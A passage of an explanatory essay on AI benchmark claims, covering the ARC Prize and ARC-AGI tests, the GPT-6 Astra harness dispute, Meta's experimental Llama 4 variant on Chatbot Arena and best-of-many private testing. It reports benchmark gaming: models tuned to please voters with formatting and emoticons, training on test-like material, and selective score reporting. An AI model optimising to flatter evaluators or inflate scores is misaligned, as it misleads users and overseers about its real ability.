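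Almost all of this law concerns companies that exaggerate. An advertiser can understate what its best model does, calling it a handy writing assistant, without breaking any rule against false advertising. Investors have slightly more protection. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that the main federal rule against securities fraud covers false statements and half-truths but not pure silence. Section 11, however, does cover required facts left out of a registration statement. A developer preparing to list its shares might therefore have to disclose an unreleased model that would transform its business, while one that stayed private and sold no shares could keep quiet.

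## The ARC Prize: what a cash prize for a test score produced

A prize organiser can ask for proof before paying, whereas courts and regulators usually deal with an exaggerated claim after the company has profited from it. In June 2024, the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85 percent of a hidden set of visual puzzles. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran them. No contest entry reached 85 percent until 2026, and by then the organisers had replaced the original puzzles with harder ones.

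### Learning a rule from a few examples

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for. The definition comes from a 2019 paper by Chollet. By this standard, Deep Blue's win over Kasparov shows little intelligence, because IBM built the machine to play chess. A person who learns the rules at lunch and plays a decent game by evening shows more intelligence, despite playing far worse.

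Chollet published a test along with the definition, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second grid that goes with it.

In an invented example, the first pair's input has a red shape of four cells on the left and a blue shape of seven cells on the right, and the output keeps only the blue shape. The rule could be "keep the blue shape", "keep the shape on the right" or "keep the larger shape". The second pair's input has a green shape of six cells on the left and a blue shape of three cells on the right, and the output keeps only the green shape, which rules out the first two ideas. The third pair has three shapes and only the largest remains, so the rule is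 not just to delete the smallest. The test grid has five shapes in new colours, and the solver gets two attempts to draw the largest in the right place, with every cell correct.

The puzzles require only ideas that children grasp by about age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and no language or facts about the world. A program can check the answer cell by cell, so a persona like those that won votes in the Loebner Prize would not help.

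### Rules against gaming

The contests run on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The organisers keep the deciding puzzles private, so entrants cannot memorise the answers. They use a separate "semi-private" set for commercial models, because testing these models requires sending the puzzles to the developers' servers, where they might leak.

Entries run without internet access, so a program cannot send a hidden puzzle to its author or pass it to ChatGPT. Computing power is also limited. In 2024, an entry could use about $10 worth. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, give the 2026 limit as four graphics processors for twelve hours to get through 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes each.

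Without a spending limit, a rich team could buy a high score. Chollet and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a language model could score 85 percent by writing and debugging about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They concluded that a score depends on both the method and the budget.

Winners also have to publish their code. In 2024 the team MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5 percent, but received no prize because it kept its method private. In 2025 ARC Prize tightened the rule by requiring teams to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, so teams can no longer use the score to decide whether their method is worth more as a secret. The 2026 rules kept this requirement.

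### From program search to test-time training

The table gives the main results. ARC-AGI-1 is the original test and ARC-AGI-2 is its 2025 replacement.

| Date | Test | System | Score | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner, icecuber | 20% | Private |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner, the ARChitects | 53.5% | Private |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, cheaper run | 75.7% | Semi-private |
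| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, costlier run | 87.5% | Semi-private |
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Released o3, medium effort | 53% | Semi-private |
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% | Semi-private |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, NVARC | 24.03% | Private |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% | Private |

The 2020 winner used program search, in which a computer tries combinations of simple operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring a grid, until one turns every example input into its output. This works for short rules but quickly becomes impractical for longer ones. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs. No neural network in that contest scored above 1 percent, and by the end of 2023 the best score had risen only to 33 percent.

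The 2024 entries did much better, mainly because their models kept learning during the test. An ordinary language model stops learning before anyone uses it. In test-time training, the program briefly trains the model further on each hidden puzzle. If the puzzle has three solved pairs, the program can hide one output, show the model the other two pairs and train it to produce the missing grid, then repeat this for the other two outputs. Rotating and reflecting the grids turns these three exercises into 24, and swapping colours gives many more. The model then attempts the real test grid, and the program restores the original model before the next puzzle. The ARChitects, who won, also checked whether the model still gave each candidate answer a high probability when the puzzle was rotated.

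### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, presented the scores of OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, at the company's launch event. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls the result a genuine breakthrough. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. But the post also states that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" and notes that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. The January 2025 PYMNTS headline saying that an OpenAI model had passed the AGI threshold was apparently based on this score.

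The model made six tries at each puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the costlier one. The foundation now estimates that these runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives $200 and $20,000. The estimates probably differ because OpenAI never sold this version, so the foundation had to use other models' prices. The foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

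OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that a solver should not need much specific training, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. She proposed testing whether such systems could handle variants of the puzzles, or the same concepts outside ARC. In OpenAI's defence, the foundation publishes those puzzles to be used for training, and the hidden puzzles follow different rules. But nobody had tested a version of o3 without that training, so it was unknown how much the training contributed to the score.

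The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the one tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium effort. OpenAI told the foundation that it had tuned the new version for chat and products, had not trained it directly on ARC, and did not offer the same amount of computing with it. Any of these changes could explain part of the drop. The December score was real, but customers who subscribed because of it got a model that scored more than 20 points lower.

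At high effort, the released o3 answered 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. If the unanswered puzzles counted as wrong, its score would have been about 30 percent. The foundation published the 82 percent figure with a warning that it was unrepresentative, because o3 tended to finish the easier puzzles first, and left it off the leaderboard. An organisation that mainly wanted to announce a record could have promoted the 82 percent without the warning.

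### A second set of puzzles

The organisers had found several faults in ARC-AGI-1 by then. Together, the 2020 entries had solved 49 percent of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search, so nearly half the test may have rewarded computing power more than reasoning. Every contest from 2020 to 2024 had also used the same 100 private puzzles, and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. A single score reveals little about the puzzles, but if a team adds one operation to its program and its score rises by a point, the team learns that a hidden puzzle probably needs that operation. Over thousands of entries, teams can fit their programs to the hidden puzzles without seeing them.

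ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize several coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole that matches it. The organisers tested 407 people in person, paid them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each correct answer, and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved.

That is the basis for the statement that people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2, but participants solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted. A program that scores 85 percent has therefore done better than the average participant, though not better than a group of them.

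High scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not carry over to the new puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' 2024 system scored 56 percent on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5 percent on those of ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 fell from 53 percent to about 3 percent. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5 percent as noise.

Nvidia's entry, NVARC, won the 2025 contest with 24.03 percent at 20 cents per puzzle. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results the foundation released on December 4. Four teams passed 85 percent and shared a $150,000 bonus. Chen received about $450,000 in total, including money for a paper. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

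Luck could have decided whether a team near the passing score succeeded. Nguyen and Trinh ran the same small model repeatedly and found that its scores had a standard deviation of about two points. If the leading entries varied as much, a team that scored 86 percent could easily have scored 84 in another run. Chance would be unlikely to explain Chen's margin of more than six points.

Commercial systems appear to have passed 85 percent much earlier. In April 2026, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, listed systems with reported scores of 95.1 and 97.9 percent, though at least one of those figures came from the developer's own blog. Anyone whose plans depended on "85 percent on ARC-AGI-2" would have had to decide in advance whether they meant any system at any price or an open one on cheap hardware, since the two dates are about eight months apart.

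### Refinement loops and very small networks

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the "refinement loop" as the main idea of that year's contest. A program proposes a rule, tests it on the example pairs, and repeatedly revises it to correct the errors. Some teams wrote the rules in Python and others in plain English. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, while the cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to $31.

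A loop can still produce a wrong rule. In the invented puzzle above, "keep the larger shape" and "delete the smallest shape" both fit the first two pairs, so those pairs alone are not enough to determine which rule is right.

The most surprising entries were very small models. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while large language models have many billions. It drafts an answer and then improves it up to 16 times. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and won the prize for best paper. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle. It searches for the shortest description that accounts for the examples, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and it solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Faisal reports that in 2026 a network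 of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

A modest score doesn't require a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a pure program search that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for less than a hundredth of a cent each.

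### What a high score says about general ability

None of these small systems can write a letter or book a flight. A network that scores 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and can do nothing else is strong evidence that the score by itself does not measure general ability. The score may still measure something valuable. CompressARC starts with no training data, so anything it learns about a puzzle comes from a few examples. This is close to what Chollet wanted to test, although CompressARC can do it only for coloured grids.

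The score also leaves out how much a system practised beforehand, although Chollet's definition is about efficiency. NVIDIA wrote of its 2025 win that ARC puzzles "can’t be solved through scale, memorization, or pattern scraping". Yet Nguyen and Trinh report that NVARC's developers trained it on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on artificial puzzles. The model had therefore practised on puzzles of the same kind as the hidden ones, though not on the hidden puzzles themselves. A person who solved the same puzzles after seeing three examples would have learned far more efficiently, but would get the same score on the leaderboard.

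Training on practice puzzles does not guarantee a better score, though. Nguyen and Trinh generated nearly 96,000 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules, and no model they trained on these beat the one they trained on 1,920 real puzzles.

The same score is better evidence of general ability when it comes from a general model. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that people can also use for other work, scored about 42 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's own tests, which had no contest time limit. NVARC's winning score in 2025 was well below that. Contest scores could therefore rise in 2026 partly because companies had released better models for entrants to build on, so the prize does not account for all of the jump from 24 to 91 percent.

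### Knowledge overfitting

General models have a different problem, which is that they may have been trained on ARC material. The foundation noticed this in 2025 while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testing software presents each grid as rows of numbers from 0 to 9 and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

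Hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorising answers, but they protect less well against a model that has studied many similar puzzles, if the public and hidden ones are similar enough. The foundation calls this overfitting on knowledge, and believes it was happening on both versions of the test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* lists as one of ARC's attractions that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A developer can therefore prepare a model for these concepts in advance, even though each hidden puzzle combines them in a new way.

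The foundation could not tell whether developers had done this deliberately or how much it had raised scores. The colour names are good evidence of exposure to ARC but poor evidence of motive or effect. ARC's puzzles have been public since 2019, along with a lot of code and discussion, so a model trained on much of the internet would be exposed to them anyway. Even a model that recognises the format has to work out each puzzle's rule. Mitchell's 2024 proposal would help measure the effect. If a model did much worse on the same concepts in an unfamiliar format, familiarity with ARC would explain much of its score.

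By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all reported ARC scores in their model documentation, so developers had a marketing motive to raise their scores.

### Narrow work and open methods

Much of the work the prize paid for has little use elsewhere. Nguyen and Trinh raised Qwen3.8-27B from 26.81 to 44.03 percent within the contest's limits, and most of the gain came from how they ran the model, for example by starting a long first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempt. For their best result, 56.67 percent, they removed parts of a larger model to free working memory on the four processors. This engineering, though skilled, brought the scores closer to what the models could already do without the contest's limits. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) similarly describes the competitive systems as pipelines of artificial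 data, adaptation, search and several models combined.

The open-code rule, however, has spread methods that might have stayed private. MindsAI pioneered test-time training for ARC in 2023 and did not publish its 2024 version. Other teams then developed their own versions, and the rules required the winners to release theirs. NVARC built on the ARChitects' published system. Case and Danger combined NVARC with their own program search and reached 31.53 percent, and Nguyen and Trinh started one of their three systems from the same code. ARC Prize (2024) also knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had moved work to ARC, although the prize may equally have diverted them from better work.

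The prize contests also made the test less useful over time, which forced the organisers to improve it. ARC-AGI-2 corrected faults that years of contests had exposed, and ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with interactive games. Without a prize, the benchmark would probably have kept its faults for longer, because fewer people would have looked for them.

### The organisers' stake

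The foundation is a nonprofit that asks for donations, and its tests attract attention mainly while they are unsolved. In the 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues called their test the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world. They had added "AGI" to its name to distinguish it from other tests called ARC, but the name makes any high score sound more significant than it is. Chollet and Knoop also run the AI research firm Ndea, which presumably benefits if investors think that existing methods are not enough. OpenAI, whose models the foundation evaluates, has given the foundation credits for testing.

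These interests conflict. A breakthrough announced at an OpenAI event brings the foundation publicity, while a low score supports its message that AI still needs new ideas. The foundation has handled high scores well. It declined to call o3 AGI, kept the flattering 82 percent score off its leaderboard and published evidence against its own test.

It has been less careful with low scores. The 2024 report attributed the slow rise from 20 to 33 percent to a lack of progress towards AGI, and said that this progress had stalled from 2020 to early 2024, even though GPT-4 appeared during those years. A low score can mislead people as badly as a high one, because scores on a test that current methods happen to be bad at can stay flat while AI improves at most other things. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for paradigm-shifting innovation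 were still science fiction. By December, according to Faisal, the organisers were citing AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as signs of what models could now do. They described this as exhaustive work on problems that people had already formalised, which is compatible with the January statement, but someone who had read that statement as a forecast would have been unprepared for the year that followed.

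The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, on what it calls the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This standard is demanding, and unlike with most definitions of AGI, researchers can act on it by trying to devise such tasks. It also gives the people who look hardest for these tasks a reason to keep finding them.

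## Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model: the 2026 dispute over test set-up

On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive test that followed its grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. Astra played the same hidden games both times. The main difference was the harness, the surrounding software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test.

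### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that ten members of the public tried each candidate game and that the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The designers published 25 games, set aside 55 for testing commercial models and kept another 55 for the prize contest. At the launch in March, every leading model scored below 1 percent.

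The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a fairly typical successful human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth and add up to 15. In an invented example, the human figure is 10 actions on every level. A model finishes the first level in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100, 25 and 6.25 percent, and its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) / 15, or about 11 percent, although it finished three of the five levels. A model that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the human player on each would score 25 percent.

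The human figure leaves out people who gave up on a level, so 100 percent is well above the average person's score. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

### What OpenAI changed in July

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in early July. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI had been puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. On July 29, it published its explanation, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

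A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before it replies, and the foundation's harness deleted that reasoning after every move. Suppose a model works out that a blue switch opens a door and a red one restarts the level, then replies only "up". On its next turn, it would see the new grid, its past moves and any notes in its earlier replies. Since it left no notes about the switches, it would have to work them out again and might reach a different answer.

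The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for about 42 grids. One level in a public game takes a person about 50 actions, so a model could lose the record of its first moves before finishing the level.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

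The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the hidden ones. With the foundation's harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones. If the two settings had raised Sol's score on the hidden games by the same factor as on the public ones, it would have scored about 22 percent, still below Opus 5. OpenAI's experiment is good evidence that the harness lowered Sol's score, but not that Sol was the better model.

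### Perfect scores on the public games

In August, NVIDIA reported a much higher score, 100 percent, for its agent system AVO with Opus 5 as the model. AVO finished all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA had first used the system to speed up software for its chips. AVO stores what it has learned over a long run, and a supervising program redirects it when it stops making progress.

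Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, got almost the same result with simpler tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 could search a log of every move and write small programs to analyse it. The model wrote 734 of these programs over 25 games.

Both teams used games that anyone could study beforehand. The foundation had released a program that gets 100 percent by replaying human players' moves, to show that a perfect score on public games need not mean much. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA or Strands did anything like this, but neither result shows how their systems would perform on hidden games. NVIDIA wrote in a subheading that AVO raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent, but warned in the text below against treating the difference as AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and the evaluation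 also differed.

It is unclear which games are harder. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's scores, but ARC Prize says the opposite in its later testing policy.

### Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

By September, the foundation had two official harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own memory-management features, which for OpenAI meant retained reasoning and compaction. The foundation ran Astra on the 55 semi-private games with both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

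| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More thinking raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. A plausible reason is that much of Astra's effort under the standard harness went into recovering conclusions it had already reached. The higher scores also cost less, because Astra needed fewer moves and repeated less work.

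The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Retained reasoning can hardly explain that result, since there should have been little reasoning to retain, so the adapter's handling of the game's history probably matters a lot too.

Extra moves account for only part of the gap. The four effort levels in the table give 220 combinations of game and effort. Astra must have solved nearly all of them with the adapter to score 98 percent or more, but the foundation counted only 167 combinations, across all effort levels, that Astra solved with both harnesses. Astra therefore failed to finish at least about 50 of the 220 with the standard harness.

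### The case for each harness

OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way customers do. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex both work that way. Deleting the reasoning after every move therefore tests a set-up that customers don't use. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI, because the human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next and would presumably have needed many more moves without that memory. The foundation's testing policy aims to test people and machines by the same procedure.

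An understated score can also mislead people who plan around it. Someone who checked the official results in July would have seen that Sol scored 7.8 percent and might have concluded that AI was years away from learning unfamiliar games. The effect was much the same as if OpenAI had suppressed a better result, although nobody had hidden anything.

The foundation argues that a comparison needs one set-up that no developer has tuned. If each company uses its own harness, readers cannot tell whether a gap between two scores comes from the models or the harnesses. Before launch, the foundation had tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. A developer could also try dozens of set-ups and publish the best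 result. If the aim is to measure general intelligence, there is also a case for letting the model decide what to write down, since a capable person in an unfamiliar situation does that without help.

The Duke result is strong evidence against harnesses designed for particular games, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's settings, which any customer can use for any task. According to The Decoder, Chollet made the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He rejected harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings open to all customers, even though they create "a potential parity issue", provided that the developer reports the settings and the cost.

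Even a common harness may not be neutral. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly over whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. The foundation had also reworded its standard prompt so that it explicitly invited models to carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more.

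Still, the standard harness is the right measure of how much Astra improved on Sol. Astra scored 62.7 percent on it and Sol scored 7.8 percent, a large improvement in two months that OpenAI did not need the adapter to show. The 99.9 percent score with the adapter is the better guide to what Astra can do for a customer. The standard score alone would have understated Astra's ability, while the adapter score alone would have made its lead over other models look larger than anyone had shown.

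Neither harness can detect whether a developer trained its model on similar games, which the foundation already suspected had happened with its earlier puzzles. The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

### Which score the announcements used

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent score in its second paragraph. A table further down compares it with 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Opus 5 but omits Astra's 62.7 percent. A footnote explains that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, whose two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". That is accurate, but the table still compares a model that kept its reasoning with an older one that did not. The announcement also quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president,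 as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test.

Kamradt's post for the foundation gave both scores in its first sentence. Willison also reported both, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower one. The Next Web initially repeated the 99.9 and 7.8 percent figures without mentioning the harness, and later acknowledged the omission.

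The Next Web also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2 to 2 percent, then back to 4.2. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, fell from 87.8 to 78 percent, then settled at 83. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. One version of OpenAI's page has all three starting figures, but the evidence for the later ones is Fortune's comparison of archived copies. The changes did not all favour Astra, since two of Anthropic's scores on a health test went up. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version and set-up.

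The ARC-AGI-3 figure had also changed, from 98.6 percent in a draft that reporters received before the launch to 99.9 percent. The explanation is fairly innocent. The foundation's results include both numbers, 98.6 percent for maximum effort and 99.9 percent for high effort, and OpenAI said it reported each model's best score at any effort. But choosing the best of several runs raises a score slightly, even when every run is done honestly.

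### Scores since September

By late November, several models had almost perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, the family that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 percent. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is best, especially as the foundation runs each test only once.

The same column gives Sol's 7.78 percent from July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6, the family that includes the original Astra, but doesn't label the harness used for either score. The GPT-6 figure matches the adapter result, so the list repeats the uneven comparison in OpenAI's launch table. The list also gives 5.81 percent for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that scored 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A reader cannot tell whether that model is bad at unfamiliar games or, like Sol, had to play them without its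 earlier reasoning. The foundation promised in September to report results from both harnesses and label each one, and the list would be much more useful if it did the same.

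## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The ARC Prize Foundation published both of Astra's scores together, so anyone who read its post could see what was in dispute. Readers had less information about two earlier results. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, when few people knew that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, for a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download.

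### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model can't win on its reputation. Because visitors write their own prompts, there is no fixed list of answers to memorise.

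Counting wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) / 400))

A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning 64 percent of votes, and a 20-point lead means winning only 53 percent. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, by using their results against shared opponents.

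Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the reply they like, and few will check a long one for mistakes. A friendly, well-laid-out reply can therefore beat a more accurate one.

### Two versions of Maverick

In its launch text, which Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, Meta reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its model Llama 4 Maverick. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The version of Maverick that people could download was different.

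When users complained, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes with their prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

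Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its headline, that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned the model to please voters.

As with o3's first ARC scores, the result was real, but the model that people could use was a weaker one.

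### The 27 private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site based on about 2 million votes and covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had run 27 unreleased variants on the Arena under assumed names shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on the site's ranking for models that handle images. Google had run ten. Developers did not have to release these variants, and the scores of unreleased ones stayed private.

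The audit also found that developers received very unequal amounts of data. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes, while the 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had received about 30 percent combined. Developers can train on this data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

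LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but weaker evidence of how far a model would climb in the live ranking.

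Several of the authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had started the study because the site rarely showed voters one of Cohere's models.

### Picking the best of 27

Private testing can raise a published score even if no variant is better than any other. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A single score has a 2.5 percent chance of being more than 1.96σ too high. The chance that at least one of 27 is that high is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50 percent. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2σ above the true score.

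Singh and colleagues measured the noise by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if σ is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
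| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of the two copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. LMArena put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. This is consistent with the table, because more votes mean a smaller σ.

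The audit's simulation produced larger gains, about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. This objection is persuasive because the size of the gain depends on that spread.

Noise is also far too small to explain the thirty-place gap between the two versions of Maverick. Neighbouring models in the Cohere experiment were about four points apart, so 22 points would move a model roughly five places. Most of the gap must have come from real differences between the versions, which new votes do not remove. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best models is good. This is true as long as the model voters prefer is also the most useful one and the developer then releases it.

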